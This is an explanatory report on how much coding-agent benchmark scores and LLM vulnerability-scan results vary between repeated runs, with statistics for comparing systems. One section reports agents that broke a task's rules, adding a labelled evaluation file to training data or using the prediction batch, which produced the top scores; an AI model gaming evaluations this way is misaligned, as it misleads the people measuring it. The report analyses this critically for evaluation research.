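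Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten attempts at each task, so they could also estimate pass@5 and pass^5. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the expected share of tasks on which five attempts would include both a success and a failure, in this case 37.4%. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%, so the share was 27.1%. The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but that is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, and the gap from pass^5 to pass@5 is wider.

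Trajectories from repeated runs diverge almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the first differing token was at median position 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were 9 and 32. How early trajectories diverge does little to predict how much the score will vary, though, since DeepSWE-preview's standard deviation was 1.0 points at both temperatures.

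On the Django task about looping over a Paginator, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the model then searched one file, whose path it had assumed, while in the second it searched the whole directory. The first run ended with the method in the wrong place and the second with a working patch. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to token 94, but a single pair of runs can't establish that, because the runs also differed at many later steps, any of which could have led to the misplaced method.

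All three models score well below the current frontier. The best solved 64% of the tasks, whereas Vals AI, an evaluation company, listed three models above 96% in September 2026. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points is not universal and advises measuring the spread in one's own setup before calling a difference of that size an improvement.

### Which tasks change

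In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, five times and counted the tasks it solved in some runs and failed in others. Their benchmark plays through each of 16 Java programming scenarios with a neutral simulated user and a rude one, for a total of 32 cases. Automatic checks, such as tests and searches for required changes, decide whether a case passes.

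| Passes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Half of the benchmark's cases, 16 in all, were unstable, though Podivilov and colleagues describe them as a small set. They also regard the benchmark as stable because its overall index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. That index averages the pass rate with five scores from language models that review the trajectory. If the cases vary independently, the counts in the table imply a standard deviation of about 6 points for the pass rate alone. Averaging makes the index vary much less than that, although the automatic checks still account for 60.5% of its variation.

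On SWE-bench Verified the unstable share is smaller, but two runs with similar scores can still differ on many tasks. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* reports two runs of Qwen3.7 Max with the same scaffold, mini-swe-agent, which scored 70.6% and 72.8%. The totals differ by only 11 tasks, but the verdict changed on 53. The higher-scoring run must therefore have solved 32 tasks that the other failed, and failed 21 that the other solved.

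The number of changed verdicts is useful because it gives an estimate of the run-to-run standard deviation from only two runs. If an agent solves a task with probability p, two attempts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single attempt. If tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of a score on N tasks, when D verdicts change between two runs, is therefore about

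√(D / 2) / N

For D = 53 and N = 500, this gives 1.0 percentage point, within the range Bjarnason and colleagues found. An estimate based only on the 2.2-point difference between the two scores would have been larger.

According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the top entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51, so the differences in their scores come from the other 164. Tasks that an agent solves only some of the time are likely to be among those 164, since the top entries would rarely all solve or all fail such a task. A lead of a few points on this leaderboard can therefore reflect either a better agent or a lucky run on those tasks.

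### Frontier models and scores near 100%

Repeated runs of the strongest 2026 models are rarer. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) ran seven of these models three times each. In each task, an agent builds a web application and then extends it through nine more requests, without seeing test results in between. After each request, another model operates the application in a browser and checks five things.

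The main score, called Grade, allows for users who give up after a bad result. It runs from 0 to 1:

Grade = (1/R) Σ a_r × m_(r−1)

R is the number of requests, a_r is the accuracy on request r, and m_(r−1) is the lowest accuracy on any earlier request (1 for the first request). If an agent gets half of the first request right and everything else perfect, its Grade is 0.50. If the same fault comes in the tenth request, its Grade is 0.95. The timing of a single fault can therefore nearly halve the Grade, a source of variation that a plain average lacks.

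| Model | Mean Grade | SD over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.694 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.622 | 0.007 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.608 | 0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.377 | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.277 | 0.043 |

Nukrai and colleagues call Fable 5 the most stable model but warn that three runs give only a coarse estimate. If scores are normally distributed, Fable 5's three results are consistent with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 0.003 to 0.03, and the upper end would make it as variable as Sonnet 4.6. They decline to rank Fable 5 above Kimi K3, an open model that scored 0.684 in its only run.

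Results from SWE-rebench, a leaderboard based on GitHub issues, allow a more direct comparison with SWE-bench Verified. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, a copy of one month's table, gives eight models' mean scores with standard errors from 0.93 to 2.12 points. The percentages are consistent with five attempts at each of 48 tasks, which would make the run-to-run standard deviations 2.1 to 4.7 points (the standard errors times √5). These are larger than on SWE-bench Verified mainly because there are fewer tasks. On 500 tasks of the same kind, they would be 0.6 to 1.5 points, close to the 0.7 to 1.8 for Bjarnason and colleagues' weaker models. The scores of frontier models in early 2026 were therefore not noticeably more repeatable than those of the weaker models.

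The five total scores of Claude Opus 4.6, the top model on SWE-rebench, were probably closer together than usual by luck. SWE-rebench's notes say that the model's relatively low standard error suggests stable performance, but it solved 52.9% of tasks on an average attempt and 70.8% at least once in five (pass@5), the largest gap in the table. GPT-5.2 went only from 51.7% to 58.3%. If tasks are independent, Opus 4.6's two rates imply a standard deviation of at least about 3.2 points between runs, compared with the 2.4 points implied by its standard error.

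Variation should shrink as scores approach 100%, because fewer tasks are left to change. If tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of a single-run score s on N tasks can be at most

√(s(1 − s) / N)

For a given score, the standard deviation between runs is largest when every task has the same chance of success. On 500 tasks, this limit is 2.1 points at a score of 64% and 0.8 points at 97%. The twelve standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured were about 40% to 97% of their limits. If the same proportions hold at a score of 97%, the standard deviation would be 0.3 to 0.7 points.

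The differences between models shrink too. On Vals AI's list, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%, so only four tasks separate first place from third. Two runs of one model could easily differ by that much. This estimate is based on arithmetic, and confirming it would require repeated runs of models that score above 95%. EvoWeb's results can't confirm it because the best Grade is 0.694, and the variation follows no clear trend below that. For example, Haiku 4.5 has the second-lowest Grade and the third-lowest standard deviation.

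Several newer benchmarks repeat runs as standard. Snorkel AI (2026) makes three attempts at each task in Senior SWE-Bench and reports pass^3 and pass@3 alongside pass@1. For *SWE-NFI*, a benchmark for improving code without changing what it does, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran eight agents five times on 188 tasks. FrontierSWE v2 also uses five runs, and its site shows the best, worst and mean results, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page. Cognition runs each model five times at every level of reasoning effort and reports the level with the highest average, according to its *Introducing FrontierCode*. Averaging removes much of the luck from a score, but choosing the highest of several averages reintroduces a little.

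### One task repeated hundreds of times

Three or five attempts are too few to show the full spread of an agent's results on one task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports 584 attempts at a single machine-learning task. The agent edits working code that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and tries to improve the predictions. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. The starting code scores 0.7148.

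The main experiment paired each of three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, and ran each of the six combinations 52 times with the same prompt, data and computing budget. Excluding runs that broke the task's rules, the six average AUCs ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The median standard deviation among runs of the same combination was larger, at 0.0107. Hardly any of this run-to-run variation came from the grading, because retraining a finished program changed its AUC by only about 0.0002.

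A comparison based on a few runs is therefore unreliable. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every possible set of three runs from one agent with every set of three from another agent that used the same model. The agent with the lower overall average scored higher in 28% to 44% of these comparisons. Guessing would pick the wrong agent 50% of the time.

A change of model was easier to detect. The three scaffolds scored 0.0091 higher on average with GLM-5.3 than with GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model from the same family. That is a difference of 7.1 standard errors over about 150 runs of each model. But if each model had been run only once, the smaller one would still have scored higher 28% of the time.

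These error rates apply to a team that tries agents a few times on one of its own projects, but not to a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, where much of the luck on individual tasks averages out.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, and they included the seven highest scores. In five of them, the agent added a labelled evaluation file to the training data, which the instructions did not allow. In the other five, its code computed features from the whole batch of flights it had to predict, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. Without these ten runs, the best score drops from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

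Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that excluding the non-compliant runs barely changes the spread between the six averages. But the averages are so close that a handful of unusual runs can change their order. Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash, which accounts for four of the five runs that trained on the evaluation file, ranks third when all runs count and fifth when only the compliant ones do. First and second place also swap.

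Choosing the best run also has a large effect when every run follows the rules. The median AUC was 0.7412 for a single attempt and 0.7548 for the best of ten compliant attempts, as judged on the evaluation file. That gain of 0.0136 is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. It benefits a team that needs one good program, but a published comparison that sets one agent's best of ten runs against another agent's single run makes the first agent look better than it is.

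### Benchmarks that measure running time

The grader adds almost no variation to the flight task, and the tests in SWE-bench usually produce the same result for the same patch. Grading is less consistent in benchmarks where an agent has to make a program faster, because running time depends on the processor, the state of its memory caches and what else the machine is running.

In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the graders of three performance-optimization benchmarks without running any agents. Each task comes with a reference patch, a human-written change meant to make the program faster. The researchers ran all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine and checked whether each patch still met the rule its benchmark had used to accept it.

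| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the original code in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

The last column is not a fair ranking of the three benchmarks because their rules differ. GSO requires most tests to run at least 1.2 times as fast as before, while SWE-fficiency requires the time saved to exceed twice the standard deviation of the patched program's running time. The third column uses the same criterion for all three, and SWE-Perf still does much worse than the others.

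SWE-Perf's median reference patch changed the measured running time by only 0.03%, whereas the median patches in GSO and SWE-fficiency cut it by more than half. When the effect is this small, a slight shift in timing can decide whether a patch counts as an improvement. This can happen even though SWE-Perf's measured changes varied the least of the three across the replays, with a median standard deviation of 1.41 percentage points. Chen, Sun and colleagues suggest that the change is so small because SWE-Perf uses ordinary unit tests, which may barely exercise the code that the patch speeds up.

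The scoring formula can magnify run-to-run variation. SWE-fficiency weights tasks with little speedup so heavily that an agent's ten worst tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in its score. Although the benchmark has 498 tasks, a change in a handful of results can move the total, so it has some of the instability of a much smaller benchmark.

### Security flaws in generated code

In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) examined whether the rate of security flaws, like correctness and speed, can change when a model writes programs for the same tasks again. They had three open-weight models write three C++ programs for each of 851 competitive-programming tasks. They ran the programs with sanitizers, which are tools that detect errors in a running program, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

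The share of programs with such an error changed little between sets. It ranged from 8.2% to 8.9% for Gemma 3 27B, from 8.5% to 10.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 9.5% to 10.0% for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B. With roughly 700 usable programs in each set, chance alone could produce differences of this size. All of these rates were well above the 2.6% that Mahmud and colleagues measured for human-written solutions, so repeating the experiment would be unlikely to reverse that comparison.

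A second tool, the model checker ESBMC, gave less stable results. It looks for possible errors by analysing a program's paths up to a set depth instead of running the program on test inputs. Among the programs on which it reached a verdict, the failure rate varied between sets by 2.1 points for Gemma, 4.2 for Llama and 7.6 for Qwen. Some of the uncertainty comes from ESBMC itself, which stops after 60 seconds, so its verdict can depend on how busy the machine is. Two runs with the same settings disagreed on 537 of the 8,918 programs, so a security score based on ESBMC could change even if the code stayed the same.

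The overall rate of flawed code can stay the same even if the flaws appear in different tasks each time. A model could write unsafe code for one group of tasks in the first set and for a different group in the second, and still have a rate of 9% in both. Mahmud and colleagues report rates only for whole sets, so their results don't show whether the model repeats the same mistakes. *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* (2023) reports that when ChatGPT solved the same problems ten times at a temperature of 0.7, its programs varied in security as well as correctness. When it tried to repair its code over several rounds, the results varied even at temperature 0. A developer who scans one generated program and finds no flaw has therefore learned little about the next program the model writes for the same request.

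## Do models find the same vulnerabilities twice?

A coding benchmark sets the same tasks in every run, so an evaluator can compare two runs task by task. When a model searches a codebase for vulnerabilities, the list it produces can vary in length and contents, so two runs can have the same score but report different flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, had the open model Kimi K3 search the same production code twice. After review, each run had 83 confirmed vulnerabilities, but only 57 appeared in both.

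### Measuring overlap

The overlap between two runs is the set of findings that both report, and their union is the set that at least one of them reports. Dividing the size of the overlap by the size of the union gives the Jaccard index:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the two lists. The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Kimi K3's two runs have a union of 83 + 83 − 57 = 109 findings, so J = 57/109 = 0.52. This looks low next to another natural measure, the share of one run's findings that the other repeats, which is 57/83 = 69%.

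With more than two runs, researchers usually report the size of the union and the number of findings present in every run. If the real flaws are known in advance, these correspond to pass@k and pass^k. As runs are added, the union can only grow and the set of findings present in every run can only shrink, so the size of either means little without the number of runs. For example, a finding with a 90% chance of appearing in any one run has an 81% chance of appearing in both of two runs, but only a 35% chance of appearing in all ten.

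All these measures need a rule for deciding when two findings are the same. Two runs may report the same flaw on different lines, one where a user's input enters the program and the other where that input does damage. Matching by line number would count two findings, while a reviewer who looks for the underlying cause would count one. Noumi and colleagues recommend removing superficial differences with fixed rules that merge duplicates, sort the findings in a set order, and take each severity rating from a table instead of asking the model again. These rules make two reports of the same flaws look alike, but they can't restore a flaw that the second run missed.

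### Small programs with a reference list

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested five configurations of Claude on ten small JavaScript web applications. Each configuration reviewed each application five times with the same prompt, for a total of 250 runs. The researchers compared the results with 44 findings from Snyk Code, a scanner that the researchers' employer sells. Snyk Code uses fixed rules to trace how data moves through a program, so its findings were the same every time.

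The table shows how many distinct findings each configuration produced over its five runs. Findings are "matched" if they are on Snyk Code's list and "unmatched" otherwise. The last column gives the run-to-run standard deviation (SD) of F1 in percentage points.

| Configuration | Matched | In all five runs | Unmatched | In all five runs | In only one run | SD of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
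| Opus 4.6, medium effort | 25 | 25 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Opus 4.6, high effort | 26 | 25 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 35 | 26 | 36 | 6 | 17 | 2.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 36 | 29 | 60 | 5 | 37 | 0.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 36 | 29 | 54 | 5 | 25 | 3.5 |
| Total | 158 | 134 | 161 | 22 | 80 | |

Of Claude's 158 findings that matched Snyk Code's list, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, only 22 (14%) appeared in all five, and half appeared in just one. The F1 scores show little of this variation. For Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort, F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, although 37 of the model's 60 unmatched findings appeared in only one run.

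Part of the contrast may come from the counting rules. A finding matched the reference list if it had the right vulnerability type, wherever in the application the model placed it. An unmatched finding counted as a repeat only if the file and line number agreed as well. This stricter rule makes unmatched findings look less stable than matched ones even if the model behaves the same way with both.

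An unmatched finding may still be correct. Two of the applications build database queries by pasting in text, which usually allows SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input changes the query. All 25 model runs on each application reported SQL injection. In one application, the function that receives the query only prints it and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. In the other, the query reaches a database, and Tal and colleagues think the reports are probably right and that their own product missed the flaw.

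If the models gave the same line number each time, these two reports account for 10 of the 22 unmatched findings that appeared in all five runs. One is false and the other is probably real, so a repeated finding can still be wrong. Models can also miss the same flaws just as consistently. On the largest application, Opus 4.6 at high effort got an F1 of 40.0% in all five runs and never reported any of the listed path traversal flaws, which let a user reach files outside the intended folder.

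Snyk has a commercial interest in showing that language models are less consistent than a rule-based scanner, and the scanner's 100% score only means that it agrees with itself. The counts of repeated findings are more useful than the F1 scores because they don't depend on Snyk Code being right, but they cover only Claude models and very small programs.

### Ten scans of an image library

In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) scanned an old version of Pillow, a widely used Python image-processing library, ten times. Their system, BugStone-E2E, uses fixed rules derived from past vulnerabilities to pick out suspicious places in the code, then has a model judge each one. All ten runs sent the same 8,115 candidates to GPT-5 mini in the same 1,345 batches, so the differences between runs must have arisen while the model was judging them.

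The ten runs reported between 125 and 147 findings each, with a mean of 134 and a standard deviation of 7. Although these totals are similar, the runs often reported different findings. Together they produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one. An average run therefore reported 55% of the distinct findings.

The scanner looks much more consistent when agreement is measured over all candidates than when it is measured over the findings a user would see. GPT-5 mini gave 93% of the 8,115 candidates the same verdict in all ten runs, but only 23% of the findings (56 of 243) came up every time. The first figure is higher because most candidates are places that the model dismisses in every run, so they never appear in a report. Two papers that used these different measures could describe the same scanner and seem to contradict each other.

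Verdicts in the same batch also tended to change together. The 509 candidates on which the model flipped between "buggy" and "false positive" came from only 153 of the batches. Each batch contains places in one file that match the same rule, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the model partly treats a batch as one decision. If so, a formula that assumes independent findings will understate how much the total varies.

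A single run gave some indication of which findings would recur. When the model judged several candidates at the same place in the code to be buggy, 73% of the resulting findings appeared in all ten runs, compared with 16% of findings based on a single judgement.

Wu and colleagues did not check whether the 243 findings were real, but they did look among them for the 21 vulnerabilities that Pillow's developers had patched since that version. An average run reported one of the 21, and the ten runs together reported four. The fixed rules had already left out 16 before the model ran, so more runs would not have recovered those.

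### Confirmed flaws in larger code

The Snyk and Pillow results leave open whether the real flaws reported change between runs or whether most of the variation is in false alarms. Galea Curmi and Wilde reviewed the findings before comparing runs, so their experiment addresses this question. They paired 24 models or model settings with agent software and ran each pairing twice on about 150 files from a real project, which they call Conduit to protect its users. Its vulnerabilities were not public, so the models could not have memorised published descriptions of them.

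Each model first rechecked its own findings. The researchers' review process then grouped reports with the same cause, examined the source code independently and tried to confirm findings with working attacks. This left 265 distinct vulnerabilities across all the runs. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | In both | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 0.51 |
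| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 101 | 89 | 70 | 0.58 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77 | 110 | 58 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 0.83 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 | 10 | 6 | 0.35 |

The median Jaccard index over all 24 is 0.50, which means that two lists of equal length would share two thirds of their entries. The real flaws a model finds therefore also vary between runs, at least in code of this size. The models with the highest and lowest indices both found very few vulnerabilities. Gemma-4-31B found all 19 of its first-run vulnerabilities again, but that was fewer than a fifth as many as GLM-5.3 found, so a high index does not indicate a good scanner.

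Some of the losses happen at the recheck, where Galea Curmi and Wilde counted 455 valid findings that models threw out and 3,979 that they kept, including ordinary bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 35 vulnerabilities in the first run and 64 in the second, the largest proportional change in the study, but its reasoning effort also changed between the runs, so the difference is not a fair measure of randomness.

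Whether a second search would find the same flaw also matters to people who disclose vulnerabilities. In April 2026, a contributor to the oss-security mailing list argued that anything a language model finds should count as public knowledge, because someone else who asks a similar question will get a similar result. Peter Gutmann (2026) replied that Claude Opus gives at least some different answers when asked the same question again. The Conduit results support both Gutmann's observation and the contributor's caution. Only 38 of the 265 vulnerabilities were found by just one of the 24 models, so an attacker with access to several models would have a good chance of finding any of the others.

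### The same score from different detections

A simpler design is to check whether each run finds one particular flaw. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) used four WordPress plugins (website add-ons), each with one known vulnerability. They combined each plugin with five prompts to make 20 tasks, and ran six models three times on each task. The last column shows the share of tasks on which a model found the flaw in all three runs or missed it in all three.

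| Model | Found, run 1 | Found, run 2 | Found, run 3 | Same result in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 50% | 45% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 50% | 45% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 70% | 65% | 75% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50% | 35% | 60% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 35% | 30% | 45% | 50% |

No model was fully consistent. Qwen 3.5 scored 35% in every run, but its results on half of the tasks changed between runs. Gemini was the most consistent, partly because it missed the same flaws each time.

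The consistency figures would also be lower on a more balanced set of plugins. No model found the flaw in the Responsive Lightbox plugin, so 5 of each model's 20 tasks gave the same result every time. On the other three plugins, consistency falls to 67% for Claude and MiniMax and to 33% for the two Qwen models.

Four plugins are too few to rank the models. Neef and colleagues also spread the runs over several weeks because of limits on their subscriptions, and the providers may have changed something in that time. The runs produced over 1,600 findings, and the researchers checked only whether the four known flaws were among them.

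### Two tests from 2025

*Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), by the security-tool developer Semgrep, describes a test on 11 open-source Python applications. For three of them, Semgrep repeated a search for places where a user can open someone else's records by changing an identifier. Three identical runs on one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. The run with three findings probably missed real flaws, because all ten of Claude Code's reports of this type for the same application in the main test were real.

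Semgrep sells its own scanner, but it also raises a practical problem that doesn't depend on whose product is better. Software for tracking vulnerabilities often assumes a finding has been fixed if it disappears from a scan. If the model merely missed it, the next scan may report it again, and developers get a second ticket for the same flaw.

The longest series of repeats from that year concerns a single flaw. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The code contained a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand, in which the kernel keeps using memory after releasing it. o3 reported this flaw in 8 of 100 runs. Heelan also counts 66 runs that reported no bug and 28 false reports. The three counts add up to 102, so one of the figures must be slightly off.

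o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs, so a single run would have missed it 92% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 of 100 runs, and Heelan describes o3 as two to three times better on this test. But 100 runs of each model are too few to establish that, because if the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of the same software, and it found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. One of the other reports described a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, later assigned CVE-2025-37899. Someone who ran the model only a few times would probably have found neither flaw.

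o3 and the models in Semgrep's test are now old, and the later studies used different code and different ways of matching findings, so the results can't show how much repeatability has improved. They do show that the problem has outlasted several generations of models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are much stronger than o3, still reported noticeably different sets of real flaws in their two runs on Conduit.

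### Repeating other people's studies

In all of these tests, each team repeated its own runs. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to repeat other researchers' published experiments. They collected 85 papers on language models from two 2024 software-engineering conferences, and 69 of the papers used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of these seemed to come with complete code and data, but the team could get only five to run. The others had problems such as missing files, incompatible software and models that OpenAI had withdrawn.

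Angermeir and colleagues ran four of the five experiments 30 times and the most expensive one 15 times. They considered an original figure reproducible if it fell within the middle 95% of the range they estimated from their own results. By this test, they partly reproduced two of the five papers and failed to reproduce the other three. One of those three, a study of translating code between programming languages, had reported that 79.9% of translations from Python worked, but the best of the 15 new runs reached only 56%.

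Two of the five papers are about vulnerabilities. In the first, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether pieces of C and C++ code were vulnerable. Angermeir and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight versions of the prompt, and about two thirds of the original figures fell within the expected range. But for one prompt, precision varied from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, while accuracy (the share of correct answers) stayed between 50% and 54%.

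Precision can vary this much when a model rarely answers "vulnerable". If half of the code samples were vulnerable, the median precision of 70% and accuracy of 52% imply that GPT-3.5 flagged only about 6% of them. A few changed answers then change precision a lot but barely affect accuracy. The original paper's precision of 75.2% counts as reproduced, but almost any figure from the low fifties to the low eighties would too.

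In the other security paper, Siddiq and colleagues had models write regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. They tested whether the patterns were correct and whether an attacker could make them run extremely slowly. The 30 new runs agreed closely with each other, but only 5 of the 26 original figures fell within the expected range. For example, Siddiq and colleagues reported that 11.8% of patterns were equivalent to the correct one at the first attempt, while the new runs gave 7.5% to 9.2%. The original experiment used a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023, whereas Angermeir and colleagues used a later one and also had to reconstruct missing evaluation code.

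Zhou and colleagues' results therefore passed partly because their runs varied so much, while Siddiq and colleagues' results failed even though their runs hardly varied. A narrow spread between one team's runs does not guarantee that another team will get the same figure later, after the model or the grading code has changed. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but a missing file or a withdrawn model would cause the same problem for a study of a current model.

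### What repetition adds and what it costs

Some security researchers see variation between runs as useful. In a reply to a reader, Heelan compares a language model to a fuzzer, a program that feeds random inputs to software until something breaks. Nobody expects a fuzzer to find the same bug in every session. On this view, researchers should run an unreliable search many times and merge the findings.

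If a model finds a flaw with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, pass@k for that flaw is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For the kernel flaw, with p = 0.08, ten runs give a 57% chance of finding it at least once, and 28 runs give 90%. With the longer input, where p was about 0.01, reaching 90% would take 230 runs.

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from repeated runs on 95 known vulnerabilities. Their employer, AISLE, sells AI-based vulnerability detection, and its own system had discovered all 95. They ran ten inexpensive models four times each and told them which files to examine, which makes the task much easier than searching a whole project. Four runs found 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities than one run, depending on the model. On average, a single run found 68% of the vulnerabilities that the same model found in four.

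The gains from extra runs shrink quickly. On Pillow, a second run added 32 findings on average and a third added 18. Three runs covered 76% of the ten-run union and five covered 86%. Wu and colleagues also estimated how many findings further runs might add. They used a method that ecologists developed to estimate how many species a survey has missed, based on how many species appeared only once or twice. Applied to the findings, it gave a total of about 302, so even ten runs had probably produced only 80% of what the scanner could report.

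Running a model more times does not help it find a flaw that it misses for the same reason every time. The Responsive Lightbox plugin makes a user's input safe and then alters it in a way that undoes the protection. Six models made 90 attempts in total, and none found this flaw. Where Neef and colleagues could follow the reasoning, the models that reached this code concluded from the protective step that no attack was possible.

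Running several models can work better than running one repeatedly. Simecek and colleagues found that one run from each of their four best models covered 68 vulnerabilities on average, compared with 65 for four runs of the best model. Twelve runs divided among three cheap models found 70 and cost $66, about half as much as the best model's four runs. In another AISLE study, *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, repeated scans with the strongest model cost $41 to reach a set level of reliability, while a mixture of cheap models reached it for under $1. That study used 50 vulnerabilities chosen because models find them only some of the time, so the saving may be smaller for other vulnerabilities.

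Extra scanning also produces more false reports. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that both traditional tools and those based on language models had very high rates of false findings in open-source projects. When Semgrep's researchers checked 445 findings by hand, 14% of Claude Code's and 18% of Codex's were correct. Results on Conduit were much better, with 5.5% to 34.5% of security reports rejected or left unresolved, depending on the model, but the models had already filtered their own findings.

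The Snyk results imply that repeated passes mostly add findings that don't match the reference list. Across the five configurations combined, one pass over the ten applications produced 71 unmatched findings on average and at least 139 matched ones. Five passes produced 161 unmatched and 158 matched. The four extra passes therefore added 90 unmatched findings and at most 19 matched ones, and the matched share fell from about two thirds to a half. Some of the 90 may be real vulnerabilities, but a reviewer would have to check all of them to find out.

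The review burden was lighter in HoF-Bench. After a model filtered out weak reports and the researchers merged duplicates, four runs left three to four findings to review for each known vulnerability found. Simecek and colleagues did not check whether the remaining findings were false.

Keeping only the findings that appear in every run would shorten the list to 156 in the Snyk data, and 134 of those (86%) would be on the reference list. But this rule would keep the false SQL injection report, which appeared in all 25 runs, and would almost certainly discard the kernel flaw. With p = 0.08, the chance that o3 reports the flaw five times in a row is about three in a million.

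Running an attack against the program is a better filter, because it can confirm a flaw that appeared only once. Wu and colleagues did this for 2,125 findings from 14 projects other than Pillow. They obtained evidence from the running program for 644 and rejected 1,099 as harmless or not exploitable. For the other 382, they could argue that an attacker could reach the flaw, but they saw no sign of it when the program ran. They had yet to test another 808 findings, so a team that scans repeatedly can produce findings faster than it can check them.

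## How many runs does it take to tell two systems apart?

Luck affects a benchmark score in two ways. The agent may have solved more tasks than it usually does, and the benchmark may contain tasks that happen to suit it. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the first effect, because every run uses the same tasks.

### Luck in the attempts and luck in the tasks

Suppose agent A attempts 500 tasks. It always solves 250 of them, never solves 125, and has an even chance on the remaining 125. Its score averages (250 + 62.5)/500 = 62.5%. Only the results on the 125 uncertain tasks can change between runs. Each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the number of solved tasks has a variance of 31.25 and a standard deviation of 5.6 tasks, or 1.1 percentage points.

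Papers that print an error bar next to a single-run score s on N tasks often use the binomial standard error, √(s(1 − s)/N), which is 2.2 points here. That is twice the variation between runs, because it also allows for the choice of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones and splits the variance of a single-run score into two parts:

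Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / N

Here x is the agent's chance of solving a task, which varies by task, and E[σ²] is the average variance of a single attempt. For agent A, Var(x) is 0.172 and E[σ²] is 0.0625. The resulting figures measure different things.

| How much would agent A's score typically move if it attempted... | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| the same 500 tasks again? | 1.1 |
| a new set of 500 similar tasks, once each? | 2.2 |
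| a new set of 500 similar tasks, so many times that luck in the attempts averaged out? | 1.9 |

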